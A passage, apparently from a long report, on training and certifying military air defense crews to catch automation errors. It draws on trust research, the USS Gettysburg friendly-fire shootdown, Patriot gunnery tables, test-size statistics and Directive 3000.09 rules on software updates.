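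Suppose the pilot would win 60 percent of fights like this one and the machine 50 percent. A pilot who thinks the machine would win 70 percent leaves it in control and loses more often. One who thinks it would win 55 percent is also wrong, but takes over anyway, so the mistake does no harm. The definition counts only errors that would leave the less capable of the two in control. To use this definition, an instructor would have to measure how well trainees do without the machine as well as how well they think the machine would do.

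SoarTech's virtual reality display showed whether the aircraft was attacking, defending or neither, gave the chance of winning within 30 seconds, and warned of coming turns. Pilots found the attack-or-defend indicator useful, though some wanted it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to calculate reliably. The autonomy also changed its assessment several times a second, so the display had to be slowed for people to follow. Taylor points out that calibrating trust sometimes means telling pilots to trust the system less.

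In a later experiment, described in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) recorded where pilots looked during live, in-flight combat maneuvers while an autonomous agent appeared to control the aircraft. The pilots also worked on tasks related to the battle. A system that helped them divide their attention improved their performance on those tasks, reduced their workload and raised their trust. These effects are welcome when the autonomy is flying well, but a supervisor also needs to notice when it isn't, and higher trust doesn't make that more likely.

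Instructors may find a simpler method more useful. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested 14 pilots with military experience and 14 people with almost none in an F-16 simulator. Each participant directed four drones against enemy air defenses, using a tablet that showed a confidence score for each of five possible targets. The system recommended an attack when a score was above 80 percent. The scores were misleading on some missions, but participants could check them against each drone's sensor data. Participants also rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet, which blinked if they had not done so for 45 seconds.

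Scielzo and Lin found that these quick ratings were a useful sign of trust during the mission. Unlike a single questionnaire, repeated ratings let an instructor see whether a trainee's trust fell when the scores became misleading. The wristbands used for physiological measurements lost much of their data because the simulator had a metal shell, and only the heart rate data was good enough to use. A Patriot control station is also full of metal and electronics, so a tablet may be more practical there.

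### AI advisors for teams

DARPA's other program, ASIST, tried to build software that understands people. *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)* (Elliott and Sandberg, 2021) describes software that would infer what its human partners want and believe, predict what they will need, and offer advice. For an air defense crew, such software might detect that one member has seen an odd altitude reading that the others don't know about.

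The researchers tested their agents in the video game Minecraft. *TRIBE* (2026) describes the program's third study, in which teams of three searched a damaged building for victims. Each team had a medic, an engineer and a transporter. After hands-on training, the team played two 17-minute rounds, each with two minutes of planning. Some teams had one of six AI advisors, some had a human advisor and some had none. A team's score depended on how many victims it rescued.

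AI advisors helped low-potential teams the most, improving their results across the mission. *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, by researchers who took part, says they judged potential from measures such as spatial ability, gaming experience and social intelligence. No agent was reliably better than the others at assessing a team, and the agents became only modestly more accurate during a round.

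The teams had minimal expertise in rescue work, according to *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), and they played together for less than an hour. Strangers with little experience have a lot to gain from reminders to talk to each other, but a certified crew might gain less or find them distracting. Instructors would also want to know whether a team keeps its improvement once the advisor is gone, and the study can't show that by comparing teams with and without an advisor during the game. For now, this kind of software seems safer as an aid to the instructor, who can decide after the exercise which of its observations were right.

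### Tools or teammates?

ASIST's managers called their goal "AI teammates," and much of the military research also uses the word "teammate." The word matters in training because it affects what people expect of a machine. Scielzo and Lin support using it for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. These aircraft will carry out broad orders and take part in decisions. Scielzo and Lin argue that if one falls short of what its pilot expects, the pilot may distrust it, work harder and try to manage its every move, and the two will perform badly together.

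Teammates also watch each other. Bhaskara describes an earlier model by Lyons in which the machine tells the operator what it is doing and monitors the operator for exhaustion or overload. If it detects either, it can raise an alert or offer to take on more of the job. Someone who thinks of the machine only as a tool is unlikely to ask for that, or to practice handing work back and forth.

Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate one of the new aircraft, says in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) that one keystroke changed his job from pilot to "something like a dog handler." A human wingman shares a pilot's common sense and schooling, while an agent may fail at tasks people find easy and do well at ones they find hard. Search suggests that an agent trained to support ground troops within a rectangular area might adapt more easily to bombing missions than to an area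 of another shape. A faulty software update could also make it fail at something it had done well the day before. Pilots who predict its behavior by asking what a colleague would do will therefore be wrong in ways hard to foresee.

People can also perform worse with a robot they like more. In an experiment that the Army laboratory helped fund, people found robots that both gave and asked for information more likeable and intelligent than less talkative ones, but missed more targets while working with the talkative robots, perhaps because the conversation took up their attention.

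The word could be especially risky in air defense because soldiers who think of an AI aid as another crew member may treat its agreement as independent confirmation, even when it uses the same radar data they do. In Central Command's account, crews made a similar mistake with one another's reports before the F/A-18 was lost. Responsibility is also a difficulty, because the Army can't reprimand software as it considered reprimanding the tactical director in that case.

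The two sides differ less over how to design the machines than over what to call them. Search also wants pilots to collaborate with agents and give them room to improvise, while Scielzo and Lin want trust to match what the machine can do. They still disagree about whether the name itself changes how carefully people check the machine. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same aid with the same errors, calling it a teammate in one group and an instrument in the other, and counting the errors each group caught. Until someone does, "aid" seems the better word to use with people whose main job is to overrule a machine when it is wrong.

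### What had reached units by 2026

The Army's robotics alliance has ended, and by January 2018 the laboratory had completed the pilot initiative behind its transparency tests, according to Military Embedded Systems. DARPA planned ASIST to run through fiscal year 2024. Its data are still in use in *TRIBE*, which predicts how well a team will do from how its members communicate. Air Combat Evolution was still producing results in January 2026, when Smith and Schnell published their partly DARPA-funded experiment.

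The work has moved on to aircraft the Air Force intends to field. *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that two competing sets of autonomy software have each flown on both of the prototype jets. An operator may therefore work with the same aircraft running different software, and trust learned with one set may not suit the other. The Air Force is also trying out AI aids that plan missions, which pose a different problem because a mission plan has no single right answer.

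Operational units have benefited from this research most clearly through their equipment. The F-16 fleet received a collision-avoidance system that engineers had designed around pilots' complaints, and every pilot who flies with it benefits from the chevrons and the nuisance budget without any training in trust. Designers can likewise use Chen's model to decide what to show on a screen. Instructors can use it too, but they have to write the exercises themselves.

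Training for the new aircraft is less advanced. An Experimental Operations Unit has begun giving them to operators, and Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of flying manuals, which Search reviewed. He writes that no guidance yet teaches operators "to judge whether a surprising agent is smart or broken." Under existing rules, unexpected behavior by a machine counts as a malfunction. But an agent patrolling an area might cut a corner to cover more ground, and an operator who always stopped it would lose the benefit it was bought for.

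Search encountered the problem himself on the first live flight of the autonomy software. The agent only had to stay within a marked area at a set height and speed. When it made an inappropriate turn, he ordered it onto a planned heading to prevent another surprise and a possible collision. He could do this quickly because the test was simple and a specialist was on call.

For combat, he proposes a manual that covers agents in any aircraft and rates each task by how difficult it is for the agent. Simulators would produce a "heatmap" of where the agent is reliable. The rating would also depend on the operator, because someone flying at full speed toward an enemy fighter might be able to send the agent only one instruction every five minutes. This is situation-specific trust on a larger scale, and it has the same weakness as the FAA's briefing on rerouting software. The map's usefulness depends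 on which conditions someone thought to test. Search recognizes this and wants operators to ask how closely the day's conditions resemble those in training.

An air defense unit could use such a map, but it should be slower to accept surprising output from the automation. In Search, a mistaken new patrol route does little harm, and people still choose the targets and release the weapons. On a Patriot screen, the surprise may be a friendly jet displayed with a missile's symbol.

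## Training the crew to check the machine and each other

The person who knows that a missile symbol is really a friendly jet may not be the one deciding whether to fire. In a Patriot control station, the communications operator might hear that friendly jets are returning while the tactical control officer is busy with a track. Even an officer who has learned to judge the system's labels well can't use that information until the operator passes it on.

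Psychologists have found that groups mostly discuss what all their members already know and often overlook a fact that only one member knows. A junior soldier may also assume the officer has seen everything, or hesitate to interrupt a superior who has only a minute to decide.

Suppose the officer misses an error, and two crewmates each have an even chance of noticing it. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 75 percent. But if each speaks up only half the times they notice an error, the chance that the officer hears about it falls to 44 percent. Training them to speak up nine times in ten would raise it to 70 percent, while adding a third crewmate who speaks up only half the time would raise it to 58 percent. The calculation assumes that the crewmates have different evidence, since extra people add very little if they are all reading the same wrong symbol.

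### The Navy's research after 1988

The Navy began to study such problems after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its program, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), ran through the 1990s and tested both training methods and new displays. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) reported that each had improved performance under stress.

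They were preparing a final experiment with six-person teams like those that run a ship's air defense. Each team had a captain and a tactical action officer, who directs the fighting. The other four coordinated air defense, managed track information, supervised identification and monitored electronic signals, so any of them might have information that would change the decision.

The program's teamwork course, Team Dimensional Training, covers four kinds of behavior:

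- information exchange, such as mentioning a track's odd altitude before anyone asks
- communication, such as using standard phrases and giving complete reports
- supporting behavior, such as correcting a crewmate's mistake
- initiative and leadership, such as telling the team which track to deal with first

The introduction consists of a ten-minute video and 20 minutes of practice at spotting these behaviors. Teams then spend two and a half hours in simulated battles, using a method called guided team self-correction.

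During the first battle, observers write down good and bad examples of teamwork. An instructor then replays the battle, pausing at key moments so the team can discuss its decisions. The team works through the four kinds of behavior and picks out what to improve, and the student playing the captain turns these points into goals for the second battle. After that battle, the same student leads the discussion. The members start with a blank form and recall their own good and bad moments, and the observers comment last.

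The replay also shows everyone what the captain can see. Johnston and colleagues cite research in which communication improved once people knew what information their teammates needed. If a sailor knows that the captain's screen doesn't show an identification reply, he or she has a reason to mention the reply.

*Guided Team Self-Correction* (Smith-Jentsch, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues, 2008) reports two studies of the method, the first with 25 Navy command and control teams and the second with 13. The studies compared it with the Navy's more typical debrief, which goes through events in order and involves the team less. Teams that used self-correction developed a more accurate understanding of teamwork in the first study, and worked together better and got better results in the second.

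This study is more relevant to a weapons crew than most experiments on students because its participants were Navy teams. But Smith-Jentsch and colleagues studied teamwork in general, and a team can exchange information smoothly while everyone accepts a wrong label. A better debrief ashore also doesn't show that a crew will keep the habit through months at sea.

The last TADMUS experiment could not have settled much either. It was meant to compare eight teams that had both the new display and the training with eight that had neither. The trained teams also got an extra day, so any difference could have come from the display, the training or the extra day, although five earlier teams that had used only the display offered a partial check. The researchers had also struggled to get raters to agree on how well a team had done.

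Rasker, Post and Schraagen, in *Effects of two types of intra-team feedback*, distinguish performance monitoring, in which team members watch and comment on each other's work during a task, from self-correction, which happens afterward. Only monitoring can stop a launch, because a debrief can't help the crew until its next battle. Crews therefore have to practice interrupting each other at full speed as well as debriefing afterward.

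Crews also need time together. *Outcomes of Shared Mental Models of Team Members in Cross Training* compared 11 seasoned teams of naval cadets with 12 newly formed ones in the same simulated battles, and the seasoned teams performed better. The seasoned teams already existed, so they may have differed from the new ones in other ways. Still, a Patriot battery that keeps swapping people between crews to fill its shifts probably loses some of this advantage, even if each person is qualified.

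### Habits from aviation and other dangerous work

Airlines had a similar problem with captains who flew into trouble that another crew member had noticed. They responded with crew resource management, which teaches a crew to use all its people, information and equipment. Hawley and colleagues wanted this kind of training for air defenders, and noted that the FAA already used its principles with air traffic controllers. They warned that it has to build on individual skill because, they said, a team is no more able than its least effective member. That last claim seems too strong, since one purpose of the training is to let a good crewmate catch a weak one's mistake.

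Reviews of airline courses have generally found that crews like them and work together better in simulators afterward. It is much harder to show that the courses prevent crashes, because crashes are so rare that even a large improvement could take years to appear. The same would be true of Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft.

Hawley and colleagues also wanted air defense units to behave more like high-reliability organizations, which do complex and dangerous work with few accidents. Their examples include nuclear submarines, air traffic control centers and aircraft carrier flight decks. Weick and Sutcliffe found five habits in such organizations. The table gives examples of how these habits apply to an air defense crew.

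| Habit | Example |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Reporting a fault in the IFF equipment even if it has done no harm |
| Reluctance to simplify | Asking why a supposed missile has no launch point |
| Sensitivity to operations | Making sure commanders know which equipment is working tonight |
| Commitment to resilience | Practicing what to do when the data link fails |
| Deference to expertise | Letting the soldier with the best information stop a launch, whatever their rank |

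An air traffic control manager told Hawley's team that such organizations worry about small failures because, at 99.9 percent reliability, the manager's center would have several dozen noticeable incidents every working day.

The evidence that these habits make organizations safer is weaker than the evidence for crew resource management. It comes mostly from descriptions of organizations that already had good records, and Hawley and colleagues give no figures for what happens when another organization adopts the habits. They also warn that people find it hard to stay wary all the time. Submarine crews and air traffic controllers had to build their own cultures, which sometimes put them at odds with the larger organizations they belonged to. Deference to expertise could be especially awkward in an Army battery, where it might mean a lieutenant trusting a private's judgment over a symbol on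 the screen.

Even aircraft carriers, a textbook example of crews checking each other, can have lapses. The Harry S. Truman lost two F/A-18s in onboard accidents eight days apart in 2025. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), before the second accident sailors had incorrectly reassembled the gear that stops landing aircraft, and they missed several chances to notice the mistake. By then, a ship in the carrier's own strike group had shot down another of its F/A-18s.

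### The USS Gettysburg shootdown

On December 22, 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two F/A-18s returning to the Truman in the Red Sea for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at them. The two people in the first jet ejected before a missile destroyed it, and the missile aimed at the second passed one or two plane lengths behind it. The Navy published its investigation, with many passages blacked out, in December 2025.

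Gettysburg was responsible for the air defense of the whole strike group but had spent little time with it. According to Air Force Times, the cruiser and the carrier spent nearly 60 percent of their time under way apart. The War Zone reports in *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* that the cruiser operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. One strike group official complained that a joint exercise had lasted just two days, which was too short to find out what didn't work and try something else.

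The ship's equipment was also in poor condition. The Link 16 network had been dropping out for weeks. The IFF system failed intermittently in several ways, such as showing out-of-date information. Sailors had not properly reported these faults up the chain of command, and those on watch during the shootdown did not know the IFF system wasn't working.

Air Force Times and The War Zone describe how the evening developed. The times are in Greenwich time, so it was still December 21.

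1. At about 5 p.m., the strike group launched an attack on Houthi forces in Yemen. Gettysburg had taken no part in planning it, and the carrier's air wing had not sent its air defense briefing to every unit involved.
2. Link 16 went down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9.
3. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, with drones and cruise missiles. The group switched some of its strike jets to defending the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called superiors to voice concern.
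4. As the jets returned, some messages went unacknowledged. People on Gettysburg thought that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two F/A-18s appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly."
5. Gettysburg had to reduce its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.
6. At 11:25 and 11:26, Gettysburg fired the two missiles.

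At 11:25, a lawyer on the strike group's staff saw friendly markings on a track that others had identified as a cruise missile. Then someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that Gettysburg might be firing on its own side, but for almost five minutes the officer supervising the battle for the strike group gave no order to stop. Other calls to cease fire were not heard or not acted on.

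Most of that delay made no difference, because the second missile left about a minute after the first. Only a cease-fire order within that minute could have protected the second jet. According to Task & Purpose, investigators concluded that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

### Why nobody stopped the launch

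U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes. The cruiser and the rest of the group had too few chances to train together, they lacked cohesion, and the cruiser's crew lacked "forceful backup," the Navy's term for challenging a mistake firmly enough that someone corrects it.

Task & Purpose quotes a more troubling finding, that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but "failed to apply formal forceful backup, as expected, trained on, and certified." They failed even though the Navy had spent a decade studying how to get sailors to correct each other and had taught this group to do it. A course can teach sailors what to say without preparing them to say it to a captain during an attack, especially if they barely know the people on the other ship.

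The investigators mostly blamed the captain, calling the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent." But they found that the captain had lost track of the situation and the crew had been unable to help. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that the investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, not voicing concerns and relying too heavily on the ship's technology.

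According to Air Force Times, Gettysburg's crew had an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. If IFF works, a track that doesn't reply is probably not a friendly jet, but if IFF is broken, the lack of a reply is almost no evidence either way. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 also took the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy, though in that case the fault was on the aircraft. Gettysburg's crew could have learned hours earlier that their own systems weren't working if someone had told them when they came on watch.

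Some of the sailors may have known that the jet was friendly. Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave an account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* months before the investigation came out. Eyer says that at least one operator on Gettysburg had received a friendly IFF reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage. Another recognized the jet from its radar emissions but apparently reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer system. Someone on the carrier said over the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but not persistently or forcefully enough to get the message through.

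Eyer relied on unnamed sources, so his details are less certain than the investigation's findings. If his details are right, the operators already knew what the track was, and more practice at reading tracks would have helped little. They needed to say what it was aloud and keep saying it until the captain answered.

Instructors could build an exercise around this by giving the correct identification to one junior crew member, on a display nobody else can see, and making the usual electronic report fail. An evaluator would record whether that person noticed the problem, spoke up and repeated the warning, and whether the officer replied. In some runs, the junior member should see a false sign that a real missile is a friendly jet, so that crews don't learn to hold fire at every objection.

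Training would not have repaired the equipment, though, and a working IFF system would probably have protected both jets even with a poorly coordinated crew. The War Zone reports that the Navy found the IFF problem on other ships too, has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown, and has started 15 training initiatives.

Some of the responsibility also lay with the fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation. He wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment problems and lack of proficiency. He thought a proper assessment would have led people to question more and back each other up better. A fleet commander, unlike a sailor on watch, can delay a mission until the ships have trained together.

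### Army and Navy approaches compared

Before the Gettysburg report came out, the Navy seemed to have taught its crews to be more skeptical than the Army's. In 2024, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared the two services in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. They argued that the Army had created a bias toward the system and the Navy a bias toward the human, even though Aegis, the Navy's air defense system, has automatic and semi-automatic modes much like Patriot's.

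For the Army, they pointed to 2002 guidance that made automatic engagement Patriot's default and to the rote drills that the board of inquiry criticized after the 2003 shootdowns. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Navy instructors also warned sailors that their equipment could fail.

CSET cited the Vincennes, whose crew missed a correct identification by Aegis, and did not argue that the Navy's approach was safe. Gettysburg is harder to reconcile with the comparison, because there the Navy crew trusted faulty equipment. If Navy culture was supposed to make sailors doubt a missing IFF reply, it failed to do so for those who most needed that doubt.

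However, one shootdown can't refute a claim about a whole service. People on Gettysburg decided to fire, which fits CSET's description of how the Navy works. The comparison also relies on a 1991 Navy manual and 2002 Army guidance, which can't show what crews learn today. The Army has since changed both Patriot's controls and its training.

The Navy's record in the Red Sea may also be better than Patriot's in 2003, when two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023, according to Air Force Times. If the Navy fired back in only one case in ten, Gettysburg's two mistaken shots would make up about 9 percent of its engagements, half of Patriot's share. The comparison is very rough because the Navy may have had other near misses, and Patriot crews in Iraq worked among far more friendly flights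 for every enemy missile.

The 1991 manual is CSET's strongest evidence for the Navy's skepticism, but it also supports a different reading. It warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and advised sailors to have as many aircraft as possible check a contact that did not reply. But if time was short and no correct reply came, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy." A crew following that rule could distrust its equipment and still shoot down a friendly jet. More qualified sailors in the room would help only if one of them had another source of information and could get the captain to listen.

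## Certifying crews, and certifying them again after software changes

The Navy had certified the Gettysburg's strike group in the backup skills that its sailors later failed to use. A certificate shows that a crew met a standard on a certain day. How well it predicts the crew's performance in combat depends on what the evaluators tested and how many chances the crew had to fail.

*Missile Defense Certification* (Biggs, 2008) compares how the Navy and the Army certify their missile defense units. Both follow US Strategic Command guidance that distinguishes three terms. Qualification means showing proficiency in a skill to a set standard. Certification is the final event that approves a qualified crew for operational missions. "Mission ready" is a commander's judgment of the whole unit, including its equipment and leaders. A battery with certified crews may therefore not be mission ready,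 for instance if its communications equipment hasn't arrived.

### The gunnery tables

The Army certifies Patriot crews through 12 gunnery tables, which are groups of tasks that build from individual skills to a full air battle at night. It also grades simulated battles by difficulty, from level 1 to 17. The table shows the rules as Biggs described them in 2008. The last deadline in it and the battle levels come from one battalion's program, which Hawley and Mares used as a model.

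| Gunnery tables | What they test | Deadline after arrival | Who evaluates | Final battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–IV, basic | Individual skills | 90 days | The soldier's own battery | Level 5 |
| V–VIII, intermediate | The crew, by day | 180 days | The brigade | Level 11 |
| IX–XII, advanced | The crew, by night | 270 days | The brigade | Level 16 |

Tables VIII and XII are the certification events, and the ones before them are preparation. For Table VIII, crews pack up the battery, move it and set it up again, with time limits on the main steps. They then fight a simulated battle of 45 to 60 minutes, with enemy aircraft, ballistic missiles and equipment failures. Under the 2008 rules, crews repeated Table VIII every 180 days until they passed Table XII, and then repeated Table XII every year. A battery also needed a minimum number of certified crews, such as five for its launchers, and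 lost its certification if it fell short. Similarly, Israeli operators came off alert duty if they failed an exam.

Table VIII matters most to commanders because it allows a unit to deploy. A master evaluator at Fort Hood told DVIDS, the US military's media service, that it shows a unit is ready for "a real world mission." The Army still used it in September 2025, when an Army captain described it in a video as an intermediate certification of a unit's ability to work together (ShirleyJones, 2025). But Hawley and Mares call crews at this level novices, so in their view the Army clears some crews to deploy who may struggle with an ambiguous case like the Tornado.

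Units also seldom teach basic gunnery tasks at the current pace of operations, according to a 2021 article in the Air Defense Artillery Journal. It describes junior soldiers in Kuwait who had to plan how their batteries would get from returning home to passing Table VIII, with eight months on the calendar to do it.

### Passing every task without understanding the battle

Hawley and colleagues warned that a trainee could meet every task standard in order and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle. The Army's task list for air defense engagements, which Biggs reproduces and commanders use to develop their standards, shows how this could happen. Its 14 measures include how quickly a system engages a target and how many enemy aircraft get through, but none counts shots at friendly aircraft. The closest measure is whether crews followed the rules of engagement, and the crew that shot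 down the Tornado would have passed that measure because it had followed its rules.

Hawley and colleagues wanted the Army to judge crews by benchmark scenarios with stated objectives and known difficulty, and to apply the same standard in schools and units. Evaluators would have to measure each scenario's difficulty by trying it on crews whose ability they already know. If 90 percent of experienced crews and 40 percent of new ones pass, the scenario separates the two groups well. If everyone passes, evaluators learn little. Each trial also lets more soldiers see the scenario, so evaluators would need several versions with different maps and timing but the same underlying problem, and would have to check that they were equally hard.

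Retakes can make a standard look stricter than it is. Graves and colleagues report that crews often repeat certification drills until they show proficiency, which is sensible in training. But a crew with an even chance of passing a test has an 88 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts, even if it doesn't improve between them. A certificate would be more informative if it also recorded failed attempts.

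Brigades typically borrowed evaluators from sister battalions, whose own crews would also need certifying, which could give them a reason to be lenient. Hawley and Mares told commanders to protect the integrity of their evaluations, with the slogan "No rubber rulers!" The outside team that tests battalions before they go overseas has less reason to be lenient, but it coaches crews as well as testing them. Its visits can last up to two weeks, and when a crew shows a weakness, the team changes later battles to give it practice. A good final result may therefore partly reflect what the crew learned during the visit.

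### How many errors a test needs

Suppose each scenario contains one machine error, and a crew misses a share *p* of such errors. The chance that it catches all the errors in *n* independent scenarios is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

An evaluator who wants to show with 95 percent confidence that a crew misses fewer than 10 percent of errors needs at least 29 scenarios, and with only 29 the crew must catch every error. A crew that misses exactly 10 percent should have at most a 5 percent chance of passing. Its chance of a perfect score is 5.2 percent with 28 scenarios and 4.7 percent with 29.

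| To show that a crew misses fewer than | Scenarios, no misses allowed | Scenarios, one miss allowed | Days needed with no misses, at four battles a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of errors | 29 | 46 | 8 |
| 5% of errors | 59 | 93 | 15 |
| 1% of errors | 299 | 473 | 75 |

Dividing three by the miss rate gives a quick estimate of the number of trials needed when no misses are allowed. Graves and colleagues saw the outside team run at most four battles a day, so the strictest standard would take 15 working weeks for each crew. Small tests show very little, since a crew that catches three errors out of three has shown only that it misses fewer than 63 percent.

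Requiring a perfect score also fails many good crews. A crew that misses only 2 percent of errors has a 56 percent chance of catching all 29. If evaluators use 46 scenarios and allow one miss, the crew's chance of passing rises to 77 percent.

Even the 1 percent standard is not too strict for a long campaign. Suppose the software mislabeled 41 friendly flights as missiles, as in the earlier example of one error per 1,000 sorties in Iraq. Crews that missed 10 percent of these errors would accept about four of them, while crews that missed 1 percent would probably accept none.

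Putting several errors into each battle would save time, but a crew that has just caught one will look harder for the next, so the results wouldn't be independent. Crews also soon learn to recognize old scenarios, so a test of 299 scenarios would need a new set for the next certification. The result applies only to the kinds of error in the test.

### Getting by with fewer scenarios

The Army could pool results from many crews. It has 15 deployable battalions, with three to five batteries in each and two control station crews per battery, so it needs at least 90 to 150 certified crews. If each crew faced three or four new errors in a round of certifications, the Army would collect roughly 300 to 600 results, enough to test the strictest standard for the force as a whole.

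Pooled results are a better measure of the training program than of any one crew. Suppose 60 crews each face five errors. If 59 crews never miss an error and one misses 30 percent, the average miss rate is 0.5 percent. The weak crew would still have a 17 percent chance of catching all five of its errors, in which case nobody would notice its weakness. Pooling also requires common scenarios and good records. Biggs found that the Navy stored detailed certification results for its ships in a central database, and recommended that the Patriot force consider a similar system.

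Evaluators could instead test crews on the hardest cases. Suppose earlier trials had shown that crews miss certain hard errors five times as often as ordinary ones. A crew that caught 29 out of 29 hard errors would have shown a miss rate below 10 percent on those, which suggests a rate below 2 percent on ordinary errors. Showing that rate directly would take 149 scenarios with ordinary errors. But someone has to run enough trials to establish the factor of five, and it may not hold for every crew. People also miss easy errors because they have stopped paying attention, and the test would not capture this because crews will pay attention when they know they are facing the hardest test of the year.

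Hiding test events in daily work would show how crews perform when they are less alert. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. At one event a week, a Patriot crew would face about 26 in the 180 days between Table VIII certifications, almost enough for the 10 percent standard. Testing to the 1 percent standard would take nearly six years, and the crew's members would have moved on by then.

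The danger is much greater in air defense than at an airport, because a crew might fire at a test track or dismiss a real missile as another test. Patriot's tactical system has built-in training software, but a battery would have to lock its launchers and have another battery cover its sector before using it this way. Evaluators would also have to tell the crew immediately after each event that it was a test. For a battery defending a base alone, the risk probably outweighs what a commander would learn.

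### When the software changes

A software update can make a system more accurate but leave its crew worse at catching the errors that remain. A hypothetical crew has learned to catch 90 percent of the system's familiar errors but catches only 30 percent of unfamiliar ones. The update halves the number of errors per 1,000 tracks but introduces some unfamiliar ones.

| | Old software | New software |
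|---|---|---|
| Familiar errors | 10 | 1 |
| New kind of error | 0 | 4 |
| Total errors | 10 | 5 |
| Errors the crew misses | 1.0 | 2.9 |

The crew now misses nearly three times as many errors, although its skill hasn't changed. It may also overrule the system in situations where the update has fixed an old fault. If the crew learned to catch 90 percent of both kinds of error, it would miss only 0.5 errors per 1,000 tracks, so the update is worth having once the crew has retrained.

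Patriot's major software versions have come slowly enough to allow time to recertify crews after each one. The Army tested Post-Deployment Build 6 with soldiers in 2006, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported in 2016 that the Army had completed developmental testing of Build 8. But most of a year was not enough to prepare the unit that tested Build 6.

AI aids may change much faster. The Pentagon is trying to speed up their delivery, and its research chief, Emil Michael, said it is embedding leading AI models in its workforce "at a rapid wartime pace" (GovCIO Media, *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). The Pentagon is also using AI to write software, and new guidance on this took effect on September 8 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

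Frequent updates leave less time to collect evidence about a crew. Suppose a crew faces one hidden test a week and catches every error. If an update every three months changes how the system errs, the 13 results since the last update show only that the crew misses fewer than 21 percent of errors. With monthly updates, there are about four results, which show only that it misses fewer than 53 percent. Older results are still evidence of the crew's general habits, but they are weaker evidence of whether it can catch the current errors.

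### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers both autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected. It requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained in a system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. The services must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

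The directive is more specific about retesting the machine. Any change made after a system's first operational test must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that it has not weakened critical safety features. Testers must identify new operating states, such as a new automatic mode, and may have to test each one separately. If an update changes how the system moves from one state to another, the whole system may need another operational test.

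The 2023 version has no equivalent rule for crews. It does not say that a software update cancels their certification, or how soon they must train on the new software. A strict reading might require retraining, since an operator who knows only the old software arguably hasn't been trained in the system's present capabilities. But a service could comply by revising its course at the next periodic review, months after crews began using the update.

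Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before the military can field them, and again if their algorithms change substantially. The officials must verify that adequate training exists and that operators use it. This could give them the authority over training that the Army's evaluator thought it lacked in 2006. However, the directive exempts supervised systems that defend occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot seems to fit that description when it defends a base against missiles in automatic mode, so it would probably not need this approval.

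The directive also requires tests to confirm that the algorithms in AI-enabled weapons "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data." Rapid reprogramming is useful when an enemy changes tactics, but each update could make some of the crew's knowledge out of date.

These rules may have changed since 2023. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. Senator Gallego's office published a letter asking how the new version would prevent autonomous or AI-enabled systems from causing friendly fire. The revision won't necessarily be stricter. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, an earlier order on military AI implied that the Pentagon would reassess its existing restraints.

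The 2023 directive covers only weapons. Software that picks out targets for a Patriot crew would fall under it as part of the weapon, but the same software might not if headquarters used it to draft a defense plan. CSIS argues that the whole chain of software, from finding a target to striking it, should count as a weapon system, which would bring more AI aids under the directive's training rules. Any duty to recertify users of the remaining aids would have to come from another policy.

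### A possible rule for recertification

Repeating Table VIII after every minor update would be impractical. A better rule would match the retraining to what changed:

| What the update changes | Example | What crews do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects their decisions | A map loads faster | Read a notice |
| How the system labels some tracks | Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Study the changed cases and take a short test on them |
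| A mode, a control or the types of target | The Weapon Safe feature | Repeat the full certification |

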